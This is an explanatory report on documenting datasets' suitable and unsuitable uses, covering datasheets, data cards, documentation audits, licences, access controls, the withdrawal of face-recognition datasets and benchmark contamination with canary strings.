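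| Comparisons between two answers | Training a model towards preferred answers | Treating every chosen answer as good or safe | Rate each answer separately |
| Text stored as a bag of words | Sorting texts by subject | Any task that depends on word order | Return to the raw text |
| Raw data deleted | Protecting people and keeping promises to them | Any use that needs different processing | Collect new data |

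## Writing down suitable and unsuitable uses

By the time the data are ready, the producer knows which uses each of its choices has ruled out. Users know this only if the producer writes it down where they will look. Several standard forms have a place for this information, but a producer can fill in any of them without telling users anything useful.

### The questions on each form

The datasheet by Gebru and colleagues opens with questions on purpose and has a later group of questions on use. In that group, producers list what people have already used the data for, where to find papers that used them, and what other tasks they might suit. Producers also say whether anything about the data's composition, collection or processing might affect future uses, and what a user could do about it. The last question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

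The last two questions belong together, because the data's properties are usually the reason to avoid a task. They are separate on the form, so a producer can describe a serious limitation in one answer and write "No" in the next.

On Google's data card, the producer picks a usage level: safe for production, safe for research, conditional (with some unsafe applications) or approved uses only. The producer lists known suitable and problematic uses next to it. Pushkarna and colleagues also leave room on the card for publication guidelines, where a producer can ask, for example, to review any research that uses the data.

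The usage level is quick to choose and read, but it can mislead. The forum's 10,000 comments are fine for research on ranking but useless for research on how common abuse is, so "safe for research use" would be true of only the first. Pushkarna and colleagues found that overview questions were the easiest to answer but had relatively low utility. Producers had the most trouble explaining their decisions, but those explanations helped readers assess risks and plan around them.

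*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) describes the template that Hugging Face's community recommended in early 2023. The producer put the intended use in a summary at the top, then listed the supported tasks. A section near the end, "Considerations for Using the Data", covered social impact, biases and other known limitations. A producer could mention an unsuitable task there, but the template had no prompt for this.

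| Form | Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, task and gap; past uses; other possible tasks | Tasks to avoid; properties that may affect future uses |
| Data card | Usage level; intended and known uses | Known problematic uses |
| Hugging Face template of early 2023 | Summary; supported tasks | No separate field; biases and limitations come closest |
| NIST draft of 2026 | Task and domain | Limitations and out-of-scope uses |

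Croissant, which the MLCommons consortium promotes, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Search engines such as Google Dataset Search can use it to find datasets, and an extension covers responsible AI. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) draws on the extension for its own list of what producers should document. The list pairs recommended uses and gaps with non-recommended uses and limits on generalization, meaning the people or conditions to which results from the data may not apply. Structured metadata make a statement of uses easier to find, and easier to copy when someone builds a new dataset from an old one, but the producer still has to write the statement.

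NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has gradually added documentation rules for its track on datasets and benchmarks, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). The organisers encouraged datasheets and similar documents from 2021, and in 2022 began to require an explicit licence and structured metadata. For 2025 they required new datasets to have metadata in the Croissant format, and added a formal checklist. Two other major conferences, ICML and ICLR, required neither datasheets nor checklists, and as far as Winata and colleagues could tell, the main computer vision conferences did not promote them either. Winata and colleagues criticise the NeurIPS rules as mostly descriptive, because they tell a reviewer what a dataset contains but not how good it is.

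### Four facts about each use

None of these forms has a single field for both a use and the reason it is suitable or unsuitable, but a producer can state the two together on any of them. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a good example among papers that describe scientific datasets. The producers of a set of climate records warn that the data near the Mexican and Canadian borders of the United States are unsuitable for studying trends, because many of the stations did not cover the whole period from 1950 to 2013. Because the warning includes the reason, someone with a different plan, such as comparing two decades, can also see that the missing years might matter.

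A complete entry has four parts:

1. The use, described as narrowly as the task itself. "Training a model to rank comments for moderators" is clear enough to check, but "content moderation" is not.
2. The property of the data that supports or defeats the use, such as the missing years.
3. The evidence, which may be a measurement, a count or an admission that nobody has tried.
4. What a user could do to make the data suitable, if anything.

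It is also useful to state what is not known about a dataset. Participants in the studies by Pushkarna and colleagues considered "known unknowns" as important as known facts when making decisions about a dataset. If the forum operators write "We have not checked the labels on comments that mix English and Spanish", people who want to use the data for a bilingual forum know to check those labels first.

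The advice to users can be just as short. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues quote the producers of a genome collection, who say they generated the genomes automatically, without manual assessment. The producers tell other researchers to assess the accuracy of the genes in the organisms they study.

The verdict also depends on what a user would have to do. A use is suitable if the data work as they are, conditional if new labels or further tests could solve the problem, and unsuitable if no amount of work on these data would help or if the producer rules out the use.

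The forum operators could publish this statement:

> These data are *suitable* for training a model that ranks new comments on our forum, so that moderators read the likeliest abuse first. Annotators labelled all 10,000 comments under the forum's written rules, and each comment comes with the one it answers. Half are abusive, which gives a model many examples to learn from. We trained a model on these data and tested it on 10,000 random comments from the following month, of which 200 were abusive. It put 170 of the 200 in the top tenth of the queue, compared with 124 for a model trained on public news-site comments. Users should repeat the test every year, because our members' slang changes. The data are *conditionally suitable* for training a ranking model for another English-language forum. The labels follow our rules, and the slang is our members' own. Two moderators from a gaming forum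 relabelled 300 of our comments under their rules and changed 54 of the labels. Another forum would therefore need to relabel the comments under its own rules, then test its model on a random sample of its own comments. We have not tried this, so we do not know how well it works. The data are *unsuitable* for estimating how common abuse is, because we chose the half-and-half mixture ourselves. Users should estimate the rate from our random sample, which we publish separately and in which only 2% of comments were abusive. We have not considered other uses, and the data may not suit them. We last revised this statement in June 2026.

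The numbers are invented, but real operators would already have most of them. They would need the random sample to test their model anyway, and they would have compared the forum's comments with the news-site data when checking for a gap. The comparison belongs in the statement because 170 out of 200 is hard to judge without it.

If the operators also rule out automatic bans, they should list false alarms and their own preference for human decisions as separate reasons. False alarms would still be a problem for a new owner of the forum who didn't share that preference.

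#### Uses that nobody foresaw

Pushkarna and colleagues agree that a producer cannot list every possible use of a dataset, so their template covers only known suitable and unsuitable uses. Three or four are enough for a useful statement, and the producer can add others when users report them.

A more serious problem is that the most harmful use may be one that nobody predicted, as when researchers used the Guangzhou X-rays to train COVID-19 models. Giving reasons in a statement helps because the reasons apply to more cases than the listed uses do. If the producers had noted that a model could tell young children from adults by their bones, a researcher in 2020 could have worked out that a model trained on these X-rays and on adults' COVID-19 X-rays might learn to detect age instead of disease.

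A reader may take a short list of known unsuitable uses as permission for everything else. The last paragraph of the forum's statement is meant to prevent this. A producer of sensitive data can go further and choose "only approved use" on the data card, so that anyone with a new use in mind has to ask first.

### Statements that tell a user too little

Four statements from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what can go wrong and what a better answer looks like. They do not indicate how often each fault occurs. Three of them come from overlapping teams at Wuhan University, so they may partly reflect local habits.

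*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,124 questions about long PDF documents, which test whether AI models can answer and point to the evidence. Its datasheet describes the gap in earlier tests well. They mostly measured whether the final answer was right, so it was hard to tell whether a model had looked in the wrong place, misread the document or reasoned badly. But the datasheet's entry on tasks to avoid is only "No."

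One answer earlier, they advise users to treat DocScope as an evaluation benchmark and not as an exhaustive picture of how models understand long documents. In the appendix just before the datasheet, they warn against mistaking better scores for proof that current models are reliable enough for real-world decisions. The paper therefore describes an unsuitable use, but someone who reads only the datasheet will miss it. Feng and colleagues even had the evidence for a stronger warning, and could have written:

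"Answer accuracy alone is not a suitable way to show that a model is trustworthy, because even the best model gave complete evidence for only 29% of its correct answers. Reports should also include the scores for pages, regions and facts."

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer the same question with "N/A" in *VLRS-Bench*, a benchmark of 2,000 questions that test reasoning about satellite and aerial images. "N/A" could mean that no task is unsuitable, that the question does not apply, or that they did not know the answer. Pushkarna and colleagues saw producers write "N/A" when they were unsure, so it does not establish that every task is suitable.

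Two of Luo and colleagues' other answers conflict in practice. They recommend using the entire dataset as a test set in their answer about data splits, but suggest training specialised models on it in their answer about other possible tasks. A developer who does both will get a high score partly because the model has already seen the test answers. Luo and colleagues could have prevented this problem by adding that developers who train a model on these questions should not report its score on them.

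Luo and colleagues also write "No" in the datasheet under properties of the data that might affect future uses, but the next appendix lists several. The questions are only in English, the images may not cover specialised sensors such as radar, and the source datasets may favour cities over the countryside. They could easily have copied this list into the datasheet.

A statement can invite too many uses and also prohibit too many. Suppose the forum operators encouraged people to try the comments on any task, but prohibited any use that might lead to harm. A sociologist who wanted to measure how common abuse is would feel invited, and would get a wrong answer. A charity that wanted to help other forums with moderation might stay away, because wrongly hiding someone's comment is a harm. The ban contains no facts about the data, so neither could tell from it whether their plan would work.

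Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) are much more cautious in *S-Chain*. Their dataset contains about 12,000 brain scan images on which doctors marked signs of dementia. They restrict it to research and education, warn of possible errors and biases, and advise against clinical decisions without rigorous validation and professional oversight. They add that they "cannot be held responsible for any consequences" of misuse. This is sensible, but nearly all of it would apply equally to any other medical dataset.

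The disclaimer may protect the producers, but it doesn't help anyone use the data well. Their statistics are a more useful warning, because they show that the images come from only 64 patients, and the 1,542 images in the test set from only nine. Images of the same brain resemble one another, so accuracy on these images is much weaker evidence about new patients than accuracy on images of 1,542 different people would be. A researcher who knew this could find more patients before claiming that a model recognises dementia.

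*RSVideo* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does better than the other three. It has 10,773 multiple-choice questions about videos from drones and satellites. Its excluded uses include biometric identification, operational surveillance, targeting and the certification of disaster-response systems, so a reader can tell whether a planned use is on the list. It also names properties that limit the data: all the questions are in English and offer five choices, the videos come from eight public sources, and some tasks and scenes are much more common than others. It reserves 2,731 questions for final tests and assigns the rest to training and validation, which avoids the confusion in VLRS-Bench.

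They reworded the datasheet's last question on use as "Which tasks fall outside the intended use of the dataset?" The original question can be answered yes or no, whereas the new wording presupposes that such tasks exist. A producer starting a datasheet could make the same change.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues do not connect the excluded uses to the properties of the data. For example, they do not say which property makes the data unsuitable for a disaster agency to use in certifying a system. One reason could be that each question offers five choices, since a model that picks the right answer from a list might still miss a collapsed bridge when it is not listed as an option. The exclusions also apply only "without appropriate authorization, independent validation, and human oversight". Validation could supply evidence that the dataset does not, and a human overseer might catch mistakes,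 but authorisation would not make the system more accurate.

### Audits of published documentation

Larger studies of documentation have found that producers wrote much more about what their data contain, or are good for, than about the data's limits. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) counted 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022, of which 1,925 had a card with any text. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 321 cards to check whether the content of each section matched its heading. They found that 43% of the cards gave the supported tasks, and 9% had at least some content on considerations for using the data.

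Yang and colleagues examined every card with text on Hugging Face in March 2023, 7,433 cards for 24,065 datasets. Their software checked whether each card had anything under the headings of the five sections in the community's template. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the 100 popular cards, considerations for using the data made up only 2.1% of the text, while the description of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%.

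The 30.9% of datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads, so counting datasets makes documentation look rarer than it is for a typical user. The large difference in card completeness between popular and unpopular datasets does not show that a complete card attracts users, because a dataset with many users may have more people willing to document it.

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues looked mainly outside machine learning. They used a language model to search 4,041 papers that describe datasets, published in two scientific journals between 2015 and mid-2023. Almost all of the papers (97.2%) recommended uses for the data, but only 8.14% described unsuitable uses or limits on generalization. Of 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023, 65.08% described such uses or limits.

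Instructions to authors seem to explain part of this. The editors of the journal *Scientific Data* ask authors to outline the potential value of reusing their data, and nearly all authors in the sample recommended uses. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use forms with questions about limits, and 91% of the NeurIPS papers came with an attachment documenting the dataset. Authors described limits in 12.37% of the papers in *Scientific Data*, which has a section for usage notes where many of them put such warnings, and in 0.68% of those in the other journal, *Data in Brief*. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the instructions, because people who publish at NeurIPS make datasets for machine learning and probably know more about how it can fail. Still, adding a question takes a journal very little effort.

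The newest documents in these three audits are from 2023, before NeurIPS required Croissant metadata, so current figures may be better. In the journals, the share of papers that described limits had already risen from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022.

#### Full sections that are no use

Raising any of these percentages is easier than improving the documentation. The software that Yang and colleagues used could detect text under a heading but could not judge whether it was worth reading, so a section containing only the word "No" might well have passed. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a limit as present no matter how little detail the authors gave.

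Two sentences that Yang and colleagues quote from real cards show how much the content can vary. One producer explains that collecting data by keywords and user mentions restricted the dataset to the lists they had drawn up, so users can tell what is probably missing. Another producer expects "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies", which could be written about almost any dataset.

A detailed section can also be wrong. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with more than 18 producers and noticed that the producers tended to copy a finished card from a similar dataset instead of starting with the blank template. Copying made the card easier to complete, but it led to identical, inaccurate answers and spread mistakes from the original. If a second forum copied the operators' statement, including the 170 out of 200 abusive comments, the figure would look like evidence even though nobody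 had tested that forum's data.

Reviewers can catch some of these faults if they have a specific task. At first, Pushkarna and colleagues gave each new card to two reviewers who did not know the dataset, and their comments were often too speculative for producers to act on. The team then asked reviewers to rate cards from "poor" to "outstanding" on five qualities, including whether readers could tell if the data suited their task. Reviewers had to support each rating with evidence and suggest an improvement, and they found it easier to give feedback that producers could use.

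A producer without a review team can run a smaller test by giving the statement to somebody who has never seen the data, describing five possible uses, and asking which would work and why. If the person has to guess, the statement is missing a fact.

### Scoring and drafting with software

Conference reviewers have more and more dataset papers to read, so Winata and colleagues propose that language models do some of the checking. Their system, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset, including its sources, its annotation guidelines and its "task utility", or how people use it to build or test models. For each aspect, a model chooses from a fixed set of labels, gives a reason and cites the supporting passage in the paper. The reviewer can then look up that passage instead of searching the whole paper.

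To see how well people do the same job, Winata and colleagues had experts label 100 NeurIPS papers and had other experts correct the results. They then rechecked 100 of the labels with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, and found that 26% were still wrong. The experts often overlooked small details, and many of the errors came from mistaking human-written annotations for machine-generated ones. The automatic evaluation made similar mistakes. The 26% error rate is a good reason to give human reviewers some help, but it doesn't show that the model would do better alone, because it doesn't measure the model's errors. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues' software also sometimes mistook a description of the people in a dataset for a description of the people who had collected it.

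Newer models will probably make fewer such errors, and they would be well suited to checking consistency. A model could detect that Luo and colleagues recommend the same questions for testing and for training, or that the "No" from Feng and colleagues conflicts with their own warning a few pages earlier. But it can only check the text it is given. If the forum's annotators stopped applying one of the rules halfway through and nobody wrote this down, the statement would be false but still clear and consistent, so the model would not detect the error.

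Scoring also depends on the intended use. Winata and colleagues mention anecdotes about reviewers who rejected papers because a dataset was small or covered too few languages, and argue that people should judge a dataset by its purpose. The forum's 10,000 comments in a single language would look poor beside a multilingual collection of millions, yet they may be all that an English-speaking forum needs. A scoring system can account for this only if the producer has stated the purpose.

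Software can also draft parts of the documentation. Pushkarna and colleagues consider it suitable for statistics, such as the number of examples or the average length of a comment, where it is often more accurate than a person typing in numbers. They think explanations of why a producer did something are hard to automate. Gebru and colleagues object that automated answers prompt no reflection. This objection is strongest for unsuitable uses, because a producer who tries to think of one may discover a fault in the data while there is still time to fix it.

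The forum operators could still ask a language model to suggest 20 things a stranger might do with their comments, then decide whether the data would support each one. The list would probably include some uses they had never considered, which partly answers the objection about unforeseen uses. They should be more careful about letting the model write the reasons, because it can easily produce fluent warnings about bias and responsible use that would fit any dataset. They should delete any warning they cannot back up with a property of their own data.

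## Getting users to notice and respect the stated use

Users can download most datasets without opening the documentation, and those who read the statement of intended use can still ignore it. A producer can reinforce the statement with a notice, a licence, a signed agreement or a review of each request, and as a last resort can withdraw the data. All of these measures burden honest users to some degree, so it helps to know first how much documentation achieves by itself.

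### Does documentation change what people do?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets on 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students. She described to them a jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces in its shops, then to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each participant received 171 photographs as possible training data. She had deliberately made the photographs unrepresentative, so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. She also gave 11 participants, chosen at random, a datasheet stating that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users and that the people in them had not necessarily consented.

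Participants spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while they planned what to do with the data. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
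| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 people opened the datasheet, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned a problem. The difference between 7 of 11 and 4 of 12 is encouraging but could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

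Users may also notice a problem and still decide to use the data. The best evidence on that decision is that the four participants who suggested replacing the dataset all had the datasheet. One of them had dismissed much of it as irrelevant until reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Another was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed but went on to read it critically, which a less careful reader might not have done.

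Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was on many people's minds. The task was artificial, and she recorded what people said, not what they would have done at work. The table also suggests that asking people about problems could help, and this takes less work than a datasheet. All 12 people without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, so a manager may learn a good deal just by asking. Boyd suggests asking at irregular times, because people may get used to answering "no" to a routine question.

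Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), studied the people who write the documentation. They interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, had them answer the 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again. Most participants found documentation useful, for example when a colleague leaves and takes undocumented knowledge with them. But they mainly wanted to use it to check whether company policy permitted a use, and gave less thought to whether the use was a good idea. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset was unsuitable for, five answered with some version of "no". Others mentioned only uses that policies or regulations forbid.

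Participants had little incentive to write more documentation. One said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," and added that most people glance at the team's documentation page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. If users do this with a colleague's data, they probably pay even less attention to a stranger's datasheet, and they may not be able to arrange a meeting with the stranger.

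Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They presented every question in one long document without the usual guidance, and ten participants chose data that arrive continuously, for which datasheets were not designed. All but two participants described datasets that stayed inside the company. The interviews explain why documentation can be sparse, but without a comparison group, they cannot show how much a better form would help.

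No later experiment seems to have repeated Boyd's comparison with more people. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of documentation tools, notes that the tools have multiplied rapidly while studies of practitioners suggest that adoption has stagnated. Yang and colleagues found in their audit of dataset cards that producers also write little about the limits of their datasets, so many users have no useful warning to follow. A good datasheet will probably make some readers think, but it is too weak to rely on when misuse could seriously hurt someone.

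### Three datasets of faces and people

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on stronger measures. The researchers followed three datasets through 946 papers that cited them or their derivatives. Derivatives included datasets made by filtering, relabelling or extending an earlier dataset, as well as models trained on the data.

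| | Labeled Faces in the Wild | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Face photographs taken in uncontrolled settings | Face photographs, released by Microsoft | Videos recorded on Duke University's campus |
| Terms | No licence; a notice from 2019 | Non-commercial research only | No commercial use |
| Papers citing the data or derivatives | 7,732 | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers the researchers sampled | 400 | 276 | 275 |
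| Sampled papers that used the data or derivatives | 152 | 179 | 114 |
| Derivative datasets found | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Withdrawn | No | April 2019 | April 2019 |

One researcher read the sampled papers and recorded which dataset each used. Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were not on their list and know of no systematic way to find them all, so their counts are minimums. They mostly studied published research, which leaves out companies that use the data without writing a paper. Face recognition is also unusually controversial, so compliance may differ for other kinds of data.

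### A notice

The mildest measure is a notice on the page where people download the data. Users only have to read it, and it works if they want to avoid mistakes.

A notice can come late, as it did for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research benchmark for matching pairs of faces released in 2007. At first, models did too badly on it for commercial use to be a concern. The best accuracy on the easiest version of the task rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% in 2021. As it rose, companies began to submit results. Only 3 of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

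In 2019 the producers added a warning against using the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose, explaining that it lacked diversity in people, lighting and pose. In 2007 they had advertised its diversity, because earlier collections mostly came from laboratories. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems whose sellers advertised their scores on it. The warning clearly did not stop everyone, but this does not show that it failed, because nobody knows how many companies it put off.

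A notice on a web page also gets lost when somebody copies the files. The forum operators from the earlier example could reduce this risk by naming their file "balanced-comments-for-training-only". A person who receives it from a colleague would then see the most important limit without visiting the forum's page.

### Licence terms

A licence, or terms of use, turns a request into a legal condition. Violating it may lead to a lawsuit, and cautious companies have lawyers who check. But the usual restriction, a ban on commercial use, doesn't separate intended uses from other uses. If the forum operators adopted it, a company that builds moderation tools could not train on the comments, even though the data are meant for ranking posts for moderators. A sociologist at a university could still use them to estimate how common abuse is and get a badly wrong answer.

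A ban on commercial use often fails to prevent it. The licence of MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 online code repositories with models trained on the dataset, only three kept that restriction. The other 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. A company that trained its own model on the data in order to sell it would fairly clearly violate the dataset's licence. Downloading an already trained model has much the same practical effect, but its legality is less clear.

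Peng and colleagues looked for evidence of how people in industry treat the question of whether data licences apply to trained models. They found 14 online discussions, some about ImageNet, which has a non-commercial licence. One person wrote that more or less everyone assumes the licences do not apply, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two widely used software libraries that include models trained on ImageNet, suggested that commercial use was generally allowed but would not give an official answer. The researchers call this evidence tentative and anecdotal, and do not judge whether the practice is legal. Dataset producers can at least avoid the ambiguity by stating whether their terms cover trained models. The Montreal Data License, for example, lets them restrict such models explicitly.

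It can be hard for users to find out which uses a dataset's licence permits. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 dataset papers that the conference published from 2021 to 2023. It found no licence information for 36 papers (15%) according to its text, or 30 (13%) according to its table. It found licences in an appendix or supplement for 160 papers, in the main text for 54 and on the site hosting the data for 16, so someone who downloads a dataset without reading the paper may never see its licence.

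Some producers also choose licences written for software, such as the MIT licence, which 24 of the papers used. Legal scholars question whether these licences suit datasets, because the producer may not own the copyright in the contents. More than half of the papers (57%) drew on existing datasets or outside sources. MineDojo, a collection about the game Minecraft, took material from YouTube, Reddit and a wiki, each with its own terms, and put new licences on the result. By contrast, one team that had collected images from many websites did not license its dataset because it could not identify all the copyright owners.

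Licence information gets worse as data move between websites. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI data come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. They reported that over 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates above 50%. A user who relies on such a site may therefore break the original terms without knowing it.

### How derivatives escape the original terms

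Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets (35 datasets and six types of trained model). They judged that 21 enabled a new, ethically sensitive application. Seven added labels for attributes such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Others made smaller changes, such as removing mislabelled pictures, although cleaning can also alter which groups of people remain in the data.

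DukeMTMC was made for tracking several people across several cameras. Other researchers cropped the people out of its videos to make DukeMTMC-ReID, a benchmark for re-identification (recognising the same person in different footage). As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, software could do all the cropping using DukeMTMC's existing labels. Making the benchmark was therefore much cheaper than recording a new dataset, and it became far more popular than the original. Critics object to re-identification because of its use in surveillance.

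The original licence did not stop this, because it allowed anyone to adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credited the source. It did not even rule out surveillance, since a government agency's work is not commercial. Producers who care about derivatives have to mention them. They can list in advance the kinds they allow, require permission for the rest, and require anyone who makes a derivative to copy the original statement of use.

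For the forum comments, the operators might allow translations and new labels without asking, but require permission for any version that links comments by the same member. Such a version could help someone build profiles of individuals, which aren't needed to rank a queue. Requiring permission also covers some derivatives that the operators haven't imagined. However, a researcher with a harmless idea would have to wait for an answer and might give up.

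### Signed agreements and case-by-case access

With a licence alone, a user can download the data without seeing the terms. Some producers therefore require people to register and accept an agreement first. Wu and colleagues found this on Hugging Face and on PhysioNet, a site for medical research data. Users then can't plausibly claim not to know the terms, and the producer gets a list of people to contact if the data turn out to have a fault.

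Registration is a small burden for a researcher who needs one dataset, but a larger one for someone whose program has to collect 50 datasets automatically or whose employer wants a lawyer to approve every agreement. It also fails easily, since people click "I agree" without reading, and someone who accepts the terms can pass the files to someone who hasn't. The MS-Celeb-1M licence prohibited redistribution, but copies of the data circulated anyway.

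Case-by-case access is stricter because the producer reviews each applicant's project and decides whether the data suit it before sharing them. The producer can catch an honest mistake, such as a plan to measure how common abuse is with a sample chosen to be half abusive, and suggest better data. In the NeurIPS review, producers used manual approval in 20 of the 238 papers. Some had sensitive data such as health records, and others wanted to prevent misuse of deepfakes or satellite images.

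Approving requests manually takes work for as long as anyone wants the data. Applicants may wait weeks, and a producer who relies on reputation may turn away a good student from an unknown university. If the producer changes jobs or loses interest, nobody may be left to approve requests. An applicant can also receive the data for one project and use them for another without telling the producer. Manual approval is hard to justify for ordinary data that users might only misunderstand. It makes more sense for the forum's restricted archive of original comments, where one careless user could expose members' names and addresses.

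### Withdrawal

A producer who takes a dataset down can stop new downloads from its own site, but cannot recall copies already made. Withdrawal may still discourage further use if the producer explains that people should stop using the data, because journals and reviewers then have a reason to reject papers that use it.

DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were taken down after an investigation drew attention to how their producers had collected the data and how others were using it. DukeMTMC's producers had departed from their university ethics board's rules for the study by recording outdoors and releasing the data without protections.

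Researchers kept using both DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after they were taken down. In a blog post about the work in progress, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan report that at least 135 papers used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derivative datasets. The post dates the takedown to June 2019, but the finished paper gives April. The paper does not repeat the count of 135, but its sample of about a fifth of the citing papers includes 73 uses in 2020. That scales up to about 370 uses that year, so 135 should be read as a minimum. A sample drawn the same way includes 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives in 2020.

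Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derivatives containing its images were still available. All of MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two file-sharing sites, and parts of it were available in five derivatives. Twenty of the code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still online.

The producers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website contained only filler text afterwards. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but the explanation never appeared in the dataset's official channels, and its page stopped working. A researcher who followed an old link could easily have mistaken the missing page for a technical fault.

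Taking down the website also removed the official copies of both licences, and so the terms of use, while the data remained in circulation, which is nearly the opposite of what a withdrawal should do.

Withdrawal also hurts people with good reasons to look at the data. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who have criticised several image collections, warn that when datasets disappear, nobody can study the assumptions behind systems trained on them. A producer can reduce this loss by keeping a copy in a restricted archive for auditors and leaving the documentation public. If the data reveal private facts about people, data protection law or the danger to those people may rule out even a restricted copy.

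### Data meant only for testing

Some producers intend their data only for evaluation, but a developer can train on it by accident. Companies train language models on text from large parts of the web, including any benchmarks posted there. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has trained on the answers can recall them instead of working them out, so its score no longer predicts how it will do on new questions.

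Much of the early research on contamination used multiple-choice tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that this left open whether the effect is the same when a model has to write its own answer. An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of the possible size. The researchers trained copies of one small model on different data and averaged their scores over six benchmarks, several of which require written answers to mathematics problems:

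| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.47 |
| 10,000 clean examples, plus the six benchmarks three times over | 53.27 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.18 |

Training on the tests added nearly 11 points. On one mathematics benchmark, the contaminated model scored 44.49, while a model with almost 90 times as much training data scored 37.50. Someone choosing between them by that score would probably pick the model that is worse at mathematics. The researchers contaminated the model deliberately and heavily, so a benchmark that appears once among billions of web pages may have less effect.

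#### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a producer puts in every file of a benchmark. Because it occurs nowhere else by chance, a developer can search the training text for it and discard every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and others have since copied its string into their own benchmarks. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on some document that contained it.

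Honest users can respect the marker with almost no effort, but it is only a request. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that it works only if developers know about it and choose to act on it, and that it cannot stop someone who wants to inflate a score. It also fails when people repost the questions without it.

Developers do not reliably filter out documents that contain canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. This suggests that the developers let through some documents that the string should have excluded. It does not prove that either model trained on the benchmark's questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about testing.

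Google looks for the text of benchmark questions and has confirmed that it does not filter by canary strings. In a reply to the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also catches questions discussed online without the string, but adds that using both would be better still. The post objects that Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of. Both points are correct, and the string matters most to small producers like the forum operators, whose questions are unlikely to be on any company's list.

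Filtering is harder when the test material was public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI, which produced the set, tested its own GPT-5.2 as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For each problem, another model received the solution and spent up to 15 turns trying to get the tested model to recall it. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite parts of a task's text and solution from its identification number alone.

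A model checked the conversations and ruled out cases where the questioner had given too much away. OpenAI does not say what share of problems was affected, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown. The company now urges developers to adhere strictly to canary strings. But these repairs came from public code that many developers train on, and the original code would carry no marker, so a developer could discard every marked file and still train on the answers.

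Keeping some questions private gives better protection. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has public questions and a semi-private set for official scores. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on the public test questions as well as the public training questions. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on the semi-private set, which it had not trained on. If all the questions had been public, Anthropic would have had no such scores to report.

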